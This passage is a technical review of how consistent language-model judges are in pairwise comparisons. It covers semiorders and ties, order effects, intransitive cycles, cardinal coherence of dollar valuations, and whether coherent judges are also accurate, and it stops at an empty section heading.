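The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce explained in 1956 why two ties and a strict choice can be reasonable. In his example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups that go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so they are indifferent between neighbours. They still prefer the first cup to the last, because the small differences add up to one they can taste.

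Luce called an ordering of this kind a semiorder. Every item has a value, and the judge picks one item over another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the values of A, B and C are 1.4, 0.7 and 0. The judge declares A and B tied, and B and C tied, but picks A over C.

The other two patterns are impossible for such a judge. A full cycle can't occur because every strict choice goes to the item with the higher value. The judge also can't choose A over B and B over C but tie A with C, because A leads B by more than 1 and B leads C by more than 1, so A leads C by more than 2. Any fourth item must then either lose to A or beat C, since it can't be within 1 of both. Researchers can use these conditions to check whether a judge's ties come from a fixed threshold.

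Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count all three patterns as violations. Their non-transitivity ratio is the share of sets of *k* responses that contain at least one:

$$\text{NTR}_k = \frac{V_k}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here *V*<sub>k</sub> is the number of sets with a violation and *n* is the number of responses. As a baseline, they asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two answers differed. Most of the violations they found consisted of two ties and a strict choice. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, attribute 85–90% of violations to ties, and the same pattern dominated in their own tests on school texts.

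A sensible judge can have a high ratio by this measure. Suppose ten responses are evenly spaced in quality, and the judge declares a tie only between neighbours. Any three consecutive responses then produce two ties and one strict preference. Such a run occurs in 8 of the 120 triplets (7%), 49 of the 210 sets of four (23%) and 126 of the 252 sets of five (50%). The judges in the study mostly had lower ratios.

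| Judge | Sets of four, baseline | Sets of four, TrustJudge | Sets of five, baseline | Sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The columns labelled TrustJudge show the effect of the paper's remedy, which uses the judge's probabilities to resolve ties. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 90%, B 5% and a tie 5% in one order, and A 40%, B 55% and a tie 5% in the other. The baseline method records a tie, because the most likely verdict changed. TrustJudge adds the probabilities for each outcome and picks A, with a total of 130% against 60% for B. A second version keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Across eight types of task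 and three small judges, the ratio for sets of four averaged 18.7% for the baseline, 4.4% when adding probabilities and 5.6% when using perplexity.

Much of this reduction may come from having fewer ties. If we settled the ties in "two ties and a strict choice" by flipping coins, we would get a full cycle only a quarter of the time. TrustJudge left a similar share of the violating sets of four, between 19% and 27%. It probably does better than chance, because coin flips would also create cycles among responses that all tie with each other, but Wang and colleagues compare it only with the baseline that keeps the ties.

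They also report that the judges' agreement with human-checked labels rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. This result has the same weakness, because they counted every tie as an error when the label named a winner. Replacing ties with guesses would therefore also have raised agreement.

When Xu and colleagues let the judge declare ties, both order effects and intransitivity increased, so allowing ties isn't a reliable way to avoid cycles.

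### Presentation order

The way a researcher handles order can determine which kind of violation appears. For example, a judge comparing the three items A, B and C, with values 1.4, 0.7 and 0, might pick the better item if the gap is larger than 1 and otherwise pick whichever comes first. If the researcher asks about each pair once in a random order, the judge always picks A over C. A quarter of the time, it also picks B over A and C over B because those items come first, and the answers form a full cycle. If the researcher asks in both orders and records changed answers as ties, the judge always ties A with B and B with C, but picks A over C.

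Tie-breakers other than position can also produce cycles. In Tversky's example, an employer produces one by using experience to decide between applicants with similar IQs. A judge that picks the longer of two equally good essays could do so too.

The order of the two options matters most when a judge is nearly undecided. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares a system called JEV with language models on political science tasks, shows this in unusual detail.

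The researchers tested 27,367 pairs in both orders. Swapping the items changed the winner 37% of the time when JEV gave its chosen option a probability below 50%, 1.4% of the time when the probability was between 70% and 85%, and never when it was above 95%. The chosen option could presumably fall below 50% because a tie took up some of the remaining probability. About 84% of the order flips came from the fifth of pairs with the lowest probabilities.

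Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive much more often on instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed at least one preference. Close pairs make both cycles and order flips more common, so this alone does not show that order causes cycles. Better evidence is that averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity by 17% to 44%. Averaging slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's intransitivity, perhaps because that judge had so little preference left once the effect of order cancelled out.

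The order in which responses are presented cannot be the only cause of intransitivity, since GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping the responses changed none of its preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step weakened the effect of order but made intransitivity more common.

In 8 of 30 cases in the moral comparisons by Wasson and colleagues, a model's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in one presentation order but not in the other.

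### The criterion

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare summaries of news articles on four criteria: coherence (how well the summary hangs together), consistency (whether it agrees with the article), fluency and relevance. They used 30 articles with eight summaries each, asked about every pair three times, and did not allow ties. The table shows the average violation rate and, in brackets, the share of articles with at least one cycle.

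| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% (33%) | 1.2% (37%) | 3.3% (67%) | 1.1% (37%) | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% (47%) | 1.3% (43%) | 2.6% (53%) | 2.0% (53%) | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% (50%) | 2.5% (57%) | 2.4% (60%) | 2.3% (50%) | 2.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% (50%) | 3.6% (63%) | 3.4% (53%) | 2.9% (53%) | 3.5% |
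| Average rate | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% | |

Gupta and Kumar conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, based mainly on a separate experiment in which the models scored single summaries. The cycles don't support that conclusion, since the average violation rate varies more between judges (1.6% to 3.5%) than between criteria (2.1% to 2.9%).

Fluency has the highest average, and a likely reason is that the paired summaries were close in fluency. Gupta and Kumar note that nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had little basis for preferring one to another. Even a clear, easy criterion can produce cycles when the items hardly differ on it.

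They also argue that the low averages hide serious inconsistency in a minority of articles, and that this is not random noise. We can test this by asking how many articles would have a cycle if the cycles were scattered at random. Eight summaries form 56 triplets, so with a violation rate of *r*, the expected share of articles with at least one cycle is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>56</sup>. For coherence, this gives:

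| Judge | Violation rate | Articles with a cycle, expected | Articles with a cycle, observed | Cycles in the worst article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% | 8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% | 17 |

Llama's cycles are spread across articles about as widely as chance would predict, and GPT-4o-mini's nearly as widely. Qwen's are somewhat concentrated, and Mistral's strongly so. One article accounts for 17 of Mistral's cycles, about a quarter of its total. A judge flipping coins would average 14 there, so Mistral's ranking of the article's eight summaries means very little.

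Cycles can be strongly concentrated in a few articles even if those articles aren't unusually difficult. One reversed answer can create up to six cycles among eight items, so cycles tend to come in groups. A few bad answers about summaries far apart in the ranking would therefore produce much the same pattern as a few articles that the judge can't handle.

A question that combines several criteria can also produce cycles, as in the voting paradox. *Beyond Arrow* compares language models by measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and decides each pair of models by majority across three measures at a time. Cycles were widespread when the measures included both accuracy and efficiency, and one involved GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 1.5 14B. But the search counted an exam subject as cyclic if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the result shows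 that such cycles are easy to find, not that a typical triplet contains one.

Narrower questions should reduce violations if mixed criteria are the main cause, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues gives no sign that they solve the problem. They asked three open models separately about factuality, coherence and helpfulness. With their baseline method, 17% to 20% of triplets still contained a violation. For Llama 3.1 70B, 45% of sets of four contained one, compared with 7% in the main experiment on overall quality. The two experiments used different responses, so this doesn't show that narrower questions increase violations.

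### Comparisons with a correct answer

Vague criteria can't explain cycles in answers to factual questions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* asked 12 models which of two artworks appeared first, which of two people was born first, and where two American cities or states lie relative to each other. The inconsistency score is roughly the number of answers that would have to be reversed to fit a single order, divided by the number of pairs. The models compared each pair in both orders, so a model that always said "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%.

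GPT-4o scored 1% on the birth dates of recent figures such as Steve Jobs, but 14% on those of older figures such as the Norman writer Wace. The paper's case studies show models assigning different dates to the same event in different comparisons, much like the fluctuating impressions Thurstone described. Ignorance alone wouldn't cause this inconsistency, because a model that had learned one wrong date for each person would give wrong but consistent answers.

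Teaching the models the facts did not make their judgments consistent. After additional training, Llama 3 8B gave the correct date for 80% of the artworks, up from 15%, but its inconsistency score fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Qwen2 7B also learned more facts, but its inconsistency score rose on every set of questions.

In another task, the prompt described 20 fictional places on a map and contained everything the models needed to work out where one place lay relative to another. The score measures errors, not cycles, but a model that makes no errors can't produce a cycle.

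| Model | Prompt gives coordinates | Prompt gives distances from one central place | Prompt gives distances from each place to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% / 0% | 4.7% / 3.7% | 72.7% / 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 26.7% / 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% / 30.1% | 61.7% / 44.0% | 76.2% / 76.9% |

The two figures in each cell are for the east–west and north–south directions. (Guessing should be wrong half the time in each direction, yet several scores are well above 50%. The published figures may therefore divide the errors by the number of pairs instead of the number of answers, in which case guessing would score about 100%.)

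The model only has to compare two numbers when given coordinates, but it may have to add up as many as 19 steps when given the distances from each place to the next. GPT-4o's errors therefore came from the calculation, not from any uncertainty about the question. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the distance version.

### The model

More capable judges usually produce fewer violations. In the TrustJudge experiments, the baseline ratio for sets of four fell from 32% to 20% to 7% as the Llama judges grew from 3 to 8 to 70 billion parameters. But size is not a reliable guide, since Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 was more consistent with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a ratio of 45%, more than twice that of the original. They suspect that training on mathematics made it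 a worse judge. Tak and colleagues found the opposite in their tests of rational choice, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the training and the task.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models on pairs of long answers to questions, taking the majority of three verdicts at temperature 0. It reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of triplets.

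These rates look much higher than Gupta and Kumar's, but the two studies may have calculated their rates differently. Jahan and colleagues call a triplet "not testable" if B beats both A and C, because the choice between A and C then can't create a cycle. If they left such triplets out of the total, a judge that flipped coins would have a violation rate of 33%, not 25%. If they also left out triplets in which B loses to both, its rate would be 50%. If they left out both kinds and the labels A, B and C were random, their figures would correspond to violation rates of about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% across all triplets.

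Few violation rates have been published for models released in the second half of 2026, and the nearest figures come from studies with unusual designs. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) had language models decide which of two software licences is more permissive, for all pairs of 93 licences. About 1% of the 129,766 triplets were cycles for each model. However, the models could call two licences equal or incomparable, and only 57% of the pairs ended up with a more permissive licence. A triplet can be a full cycle only if all three pairs have a winner, so a forced choice might have produced a higher rate.

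JEV had a similar rate. When it compared every pair among 80 responses, 639 of the 82,160 triplets (0.8%) were circular, giving a ζ of 0.97. Its choice probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98% of the triplets tested but the strong form in only 80%, so it was more consistent about which response was better than about how clearly it was better.

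## Asking for the same judgment in a different form

In both the triplet test and the repeat test, researchers always ask "which of these has more of X?", even when they swap the two items or move on to another pair. A judge can therefore pass by applying any stable rule to that one question. A harder test is to ask for the same judgment in another form and check whether the answers fit together. A model that picks Ann over Ben as the more urgent patient should also pick Ben as the less urgent one. If it scores both patients from 0 to 100, it should give Ann the higher score.

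### "Which is worse?"

The simplest change of form is to negate the question. Liu and colleagues asked their ten models which of two summaries had better coherence and, in a separate prompt, which had worse coherence. They did the same for search results (more or less relevant) and for events in a story (later or earlier). Their score is the share of prompts on which the model reverses its answer, as it should:

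$$s_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\text{prompts on which the model reverses its answer}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

If the two answers were unrelated, the score would be about 50%. A model that ignores the word "worse" and repeats its first answer scores 0%, though its judgments may be perfectly transitive and stay the same when the order of the options is swapped. A model that always answers "A" also scores 0%.

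The table shows results for four of the models when they answered without reasoning. The first figure in each cell is *s*<sub>tran</sub>(5), the share of five-item subsets that contain no cycle, and the second is the negation score.

| Model | Summaries | Search results | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% / 51.2% | 90.5% / 82.1% | 95.9% / 76.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% / 48.9% | 73.0% / 79.1% | 88.2% / 63.3% |
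| Phi-3-mini | 92.8% / 75.1% | 92.5% / 39.4% | 97.2% / 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1% / 84.9% | 95.1% / 89.2% | 93.8% / 91.1% |

On summaries, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B reversed their answers about half the time, as expected by chance, although more than 90% of their subsets of five contained no cycle. On search results, Phi-3-mini repeated its answer more often than it reversed it. The score doesn't show whether a model ignored the negation, favoured one letter or was nearly undecided.

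Reasoning step by step before answering also affected the models' transitivity and negation scores differently. Transitivity fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, while the negation score rose in 14 and fell in 16.

A training experiment separates the two more clearly. Liu and colleagues took human comparisons of summaries, reversed a tenth of them to simulate errors, estimated a ranking from the result and used it to generate comparisons without contradictions. Training Llama 3 8B on these comparisons raised *s*<sub>tran</sub>(5) from 81% to 95%, and the share of answers that stayed the same after a swap from 70% to 91%. The negation score, which measures how often the model treats "worse" as the opposite of "better", fell slightly, from 64% to 61%, and rose to 88% only when the training data also included negated comparisons.

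Newer models still have trouble with negation, at least in a different task. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave eight models pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation that should have changed the answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 29% to 63% of cases, and even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often gave the same answer to both prompts. The prompts did not ask for a choice between two items, so these rates may not apply to judges.

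### Scores and choices

A judge can also contradict itself by giving A the higher score and then choosing B. Wang and colleagues call this kind of mismatch score-comparison inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* treats it as a separate dimension of a judge's reliability.

The mismatch can be large. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studied models that judge recorded speech. Speech with richer content had no consistent advantage when the models scored recordings one at a time, but in direct comparisons they picked the richer version 57% to 85% of the time. For two of the models, the correlations between scores and choices on the same items were only 0.14 and 0.10.

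A mismatch between scores and choices isn't always a contradiction. One of the speech judges gave recordings the same average score after the researchers made them louder, yet it picked the louder version 59% of the time. A coarse scale can hide a small preference, as GPT-5's tied scores did. Sometimes the scores are more informative than the choices, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where the scores were nearly equal and the choices were unstable.

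Scores and choices are hard to compare because they have no common unit. If a judge scores two essays 80 and 75, those scores don't determine how often it should pick the first. Prices are easier to check because a model can give both the value of one item and the difference in value between two items in dollars.

### Adding up amounts of money

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used prices to build such a test. They were considering software that chooses flights or apartments for a user. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, a language model turns the description into numbers, and the software acts on those numbers as if they came from one stable set of values.

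The model answers two types of question. An item query describes an item without a price and asks for the most the user would pay for it. An offer-pair query describes two offers, each an item with a listed price, and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the offers. This change is positive if the second offer is better and negative if it is worse.

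To connect the two, Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, which economists call quasi-linearity. Suppose the first offer is item *x* at price *p*, and the second is item *y* at price *q*. If *U* is the value of an item in dollars and *r* is the price change that makes the offers equal, then U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, so

$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

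This gives two checks:

- **Path check:** the price change for going directly from one offer to another should equal the sum of the changes along a path through other offers.
- **Value check:** the price change should equal the difference between the two stated values, after subtracting the listed prices.

Suppose a hotel lists a small room at $100, a medium one at $150 and a large one at $200. A model puts the most the user would pay at $140, $220 and $300, so the rooms are worth $40, $70 and $100 more to the user than they cost. When asked about pairs of rooms, it gives the price changes in the middle column.

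| From | Stated price change | Change implied by the stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Small to medium | +$20 | $70 − $40 = +$30 |
| Medium to large | +$25 | $100 − $70 = +$30 |
| Small to large | +$90 | $100 − $40 = +$60 |

All the price changes are positive, so the model prefers large to medium, medium to small, and large to small. This ranking is transitive, and the stated values lead to the same one. But the two steps add up to $45, not $90, so the answers fail the path check. They also fail the value check, because the stated values imply a change of $60.

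The amounts matter when prices change. If the large room becomes $70 more expensive, it is still $20 better than the small room according to the direct answer, but $10 worse according to the stated values and $25 worse according to the two steps.

The model in this example is ordinally coherent, because one ranking fits its choices, but not cardinally coherent, because no set of dollar values fits its amounts. Cardinal coherence implies ordinal coherence, since dollar values always put the offers in an order, but the converse is false. The Bradley–Terry model constrains choice probabilities in a similar way, because the score difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

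Ford and colleagues show that offer-pair answers fit a single set of values exactly when the amounts around every closed loop add up to zero. In the example, going from small to medium to large and back to small gives 20 + 25 − 90 = −45. If every loop adds up to zero, all paths between two offers give the same total, so we can set one offer's value to zero and find the others by adding up the amounts along any path. In a circular triplet, all three amounts around the loop have the same sign, so they can't add up to zero. Every circular triplet is therefore a cardinal violation, but a cardinal violation can occur without a cycle.

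### How six models did

The experiment used 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms. The hotel rooms differed only in star rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5), and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. For each domain, Ford and colleagues wrote three descriptions of a user's wishes, one of which begins "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." They chose 48 pairs of offers in total. For each pair they asked one direct question and four more along two paths, each through one intermediate offer. Another 60 item queries brought the total to 300 questions.

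In July 2026, six models each answered every question 15 times, each time in a new conversation so that they could not adjust an answer to fit earlier ones. Ford and colleagues compared the average answers and counted a failure if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. A judge that was coherent on average would fail about 5% of the time. They counted a reversal if the two methods' confidence intervals were on opposite sides of zero, meaning that the methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

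| Model | Path check: failures | Path check: reversals | Value check: failures | Value check: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

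The six models failed the value check in 211 of 288 comparisons (73%), but reversed their preferred offer in only 19 (7%). They failed the path check in 251 of 576 comparisons, with seven reversals. Any clear cycle among two offers and the one on the path between them would have counted as a reversal, so these models would have done almost perfectly on a triplet test of the same offers.

The failures are not independent, because each hotel room's stated value is used in several comparisons. One odd value can make several of them fail, much as one reversed answer can create many circular triplets.

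### How large the misfit is

A confidence interval can exclude zero even if two amounts differ by very little. Ford and colleagues therefore also looked for the set of item values that came closest to all of a model's average answers, and measured how far off it still was. For a set of *Q* questions,

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q} \sum_{c=1}^{Q} \big(\text{average answer to } c - \text{answer implied by the best values}\big)^2}$$

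In the three-room example, the best values are $135, $218.75 and $306.25, with a typical misfit of about $11, or 7.5% of the average listed price. The results for the six models, averaged over the three descriptions of the user's wishes, were as follows.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
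| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

Ford and colleagues tested each combination of domain and description separately, which gives nine tests per model. After they corrected for the number of tests, five models failed all nine and Qwen failed four. Noise that varies in size between items can't explain these failures, because the test compares averages and such noise cancels out. It could, however, explain some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues attribute to several orderings.

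Qwen's low failure rates don't show that it is the most coherent of the six models. Its misfit for apartments was larger than Claude's ($65 against $38), yet it failed the value check for only 4 of 18 pairs of apartments, while Claude failed it for 14. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more from one call to the next, which widens the confidence intervals and makes a real disagreement harder to detect. For one description of an apartment hunter, there was a 38% probability that chance alone would produce a misfit as large as Qwen's. A model whose answers vary less is more likely to fail the check with the same misfit, so it is better to compare failure rates together with the size of the misfit.

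Hotels had by far the largest misfit but only one of the 19 reversals in the value check, compared with 12 for flights and six for apartments. The hotel offers probably differed so much from each other that even a large error in the amount rarely changed the winner. For flights, an error of $20 could reverse a choice between two offers of nearly equal value. Close pairs also produce most cycles and order flips.

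The reason the hotel amounts fit so badly is less clear. Fitting three values to 23 hotel questions leaves less room to absorb errors than fitting 21 values to 39 apartment questions, but if the errors were random, this would increase the misfit by a factor of only about 1.4. The extreme prices may matter more. If a user would need a discount of more than $100 to accept a half-star room that costs $100, the consistent answer is a price below zero, which a model may be unlikely to give.

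To test longer paths, Ford and colleagues ran a supplementary experiment that divided each of four changes, two in an apartment's floor area and two in a flight's duration, into 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 5.7% of the price with two steps to 17.1% with 16 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS. All six models had larger gaps with 8 or 16 steps than with two. Small errors in the same direction would have this effect. For example, answers that are $3 too high at each step would make the sum $48 too high after 16 steps. Four paths are too few to show how quickly the gap grows in general.

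### What could explain the gap

Some of the failures may come from wording. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question, so they could not check whether answers differed more between types than between paraphrases of the same type. Paraphrasing alone can have a large effect. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices between hotel rooms at different prices to estimate how much they would pay for room features, and the estimates varied widely across paraphrases of the prompt.

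*PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that book travel, also found that the dollar values depended on the format of the prompt. The format affected how strongly a model favored one option over another, but not which option it favored. This fits the results from Ford and colleagues, in which the amounts disagreed far more often than the preferred offers did.

The assumption about money is another possible cause. It implies that an extra $500 of rent hurts a tenant equally whether they already pay $1,400 or $3,400. A tenant with a fixed budget would disagree, and could fail both checks without being confused. The item query is also ambiguous. Ford and colleagues interpret the answer as the item's value compared with buying nothing, but the prompt doesn't mention that alternative, so a model might estimate a fair market price instead.

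People might not do much better. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, but they note that what people say they would pay also depends on how one asks. They built the items by hand, so the failure rates do not describe real flights or real users. Their results still show that software that mixes the two types of question, or adds up small steps, can recommend something different from software that asks directly.

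A model could also pass both checks while giving incorrect amounts. If it overstated the value of every item by $50, the error would cancel out in every difference.

### Mistakes that survive a paraphrase

Factual questions allow a similar test without any assumption about money. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-4o made the same mistakes when asked for the same information in different ways. Mistakes are more informative than correct answers here, because correct answers agree even if the model produced them by unrelated means. Two identical mistakes are unlikely to be a coincidence when there are many ways to be wrong.

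GPT-4o made the same mistakes when Wolfram and Schein changed the phrasing or language of the prompt. But its answers were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They concluded that the model's responses may not reflect a single picture of the world.

Suppose a model gives 1150 as the birth year of a writer who was born in 1110. It may give the same wrong year when asked in French. If it is then asked whether this writer was older than one born in 1130, a model that relied on its own date would say no. If it says yes, the answer is correct but contradicts the date. A researcher who had only translated the first question would have missed this contradiction.

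The stability across phrasings seems to conflict with the hotel estimates, which varied widely between paraphrases. This may be because what an unnamed traveller would pay for a view has no single correct answer. A birth year does, so a model can learn one answer and repeat it, even if it learned the wrong one.

Paraphrasing or translating a question is closer to repeating it than to changing its form. To check a model's comparisons of city populations, a researcher could instead ask for each city's population separately and see whether the model gives a larger number for the city it picked as larger.

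## Whether coherent judges are accurate judges

A judge can be coherent and still wrong. But if coherent judges were usually accurate, a researcher without an answer key could choose between models by counting their contradictions. Several studies have tested this idea by comparing models' coherence with how often they agree with people or with known correct answers.

### A benchmark without an answer key

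*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that coherence can serve as a proxy for accuracy. It introduces SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions that needs no labels. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality.

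SAGE produces two scores. One is the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts per question that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The table shows both scores for five of the 13 models tested and for 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions.

| Judge | Order flips, easy | Order flips, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
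|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but swapping the order of the answers still changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs. (The abstract gives a similar figure for GPT-5, but the results show 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.) The paper concludes from the students' scores that human labels are not a reliable gold standard. But the two orders of each pair went to different students, so these scores measure disagreement between people, not how often one person would contradict themselves.

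To test whether the scores track accuracy, the paper compared them with the same models' error rates on two labeled benchmarks. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, each pair contains a correct response and an incorrect one designed to look appealing. RewardBench 2 supplied correct choices for 599 of SAGE's questions. Models that contradicted themselves more also made more errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.80 for LLMBar and between 0.88 and 0.89 for RewardBench 2.

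These high correlations are evidence more about order flips than about transitivity. When a swap changes a verdict, at least one of the two verdicts has to change to fit any ranking, so order flips set a minimum for the second score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, flips on 25% of 15 pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes needed. Across all 13 models, flips account for between 89% and 98% of the changes needed on the hard version, so the second score adds little information about cycles.

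The correlations also come from models that differ widely in ability, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models do better on most tests, so coherence and accuracy would rise together even if neither affected the other. Measuring coherence therefore helps a researcher tell strong judges from weak ones, but it may not help with two models of similar ability.

The paper also argues that if the correct answers fit a ranking, a judge whose verdicts fit no ranking must have made at least as many mistakes as the number of verdicts that would have to change to fit one. By this reasoning, at least 14% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on the hard version were wrong, and at least 30% of Llama's. This is a sound way to show that a judge is inaccurate, provided that correct answers exist, but it can't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge with no contradictions could be wrong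 in anywhere from none to all of its verdicts.

This limits what we can conclude from the paper's attempts to improve judges. In one experiment, a model wrote a list of criteria for each question and used it to judge every pair of answers. Order flips fell by 16% and the number of changes needed by 11%. The paper presents the fixed list as a way to avoid "situational preference", its term for using different criteria for different pairs. The list made the verdicts more coherent, but a list that rewarded length above all else could do the same.

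### Training a model to be more coherent

Comparing different versions of one model avoids some of the problems of comparing strong models with weak ones. Liu and colleagues did this in the Llama 3 8B training experiment described earlier. They trained one version on the repaired comparisons and another on the noisy comparisons, with a tenth of the labels still reversed.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Subsets of five without a cycle | Same answer after a swap |
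|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

Training on the noisy comparisons improved all three measures. We would expect this if the model learned something about which summaries people prefer, since a judge with clearer preferences is more consistent. Repairing the data then cut the share of subsets with a cycle from 8.1% to 4.6%, but agreement with people stayed the same.

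One reason may be that removing contradictions doesn't necessarily remove mistakes. The repair ranks the summaries by their wins and losses, and with only about six comparisons per text, a reversed label can easily distort that ranking instead of standing out as an error. The repaired comparisons are then consistent with each other but still contain the mistake. Liu and colleagues present the result as a success because coherence improved without reducing agreement with people. Accuracy did not improve, although a test on 200 examples could have missed a small gain.

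Their results for ten models without this training suggest that the type of coherence matters. We can calculate the rank correlation between each measure of coherence and agreement with people:

| Task | Transitivity | Same answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Search results | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Order of events | −0.14 | 0.47 |

Each of these figures is uncertain because only ten models were tested, but the correlation is higher for stability under swaps than for transitivity in all three tasks. The weak result for transitivity may come partly from the fixed order of items in that test, which lets a model score well by favouring one position.

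Liu and colleagues also used five of the models to rank summaries by merge sort, which relies on transitivity. Phi-3-mini produced a better ranking than GPT-3.5, although it agreed with people slightly less often on individual pairs, and they attribute this to its better transitivity. But the difference was tiny, with correlations of 0.339 and 0.335 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B was more transitive than either but produced the worst ranking of the five, with a correlation of 0.277. It also agreed with people least often on individual pairs. Across the five models, this agreement predicts ranking quality much better than transitivity does.

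### Close pairs and distant pairs

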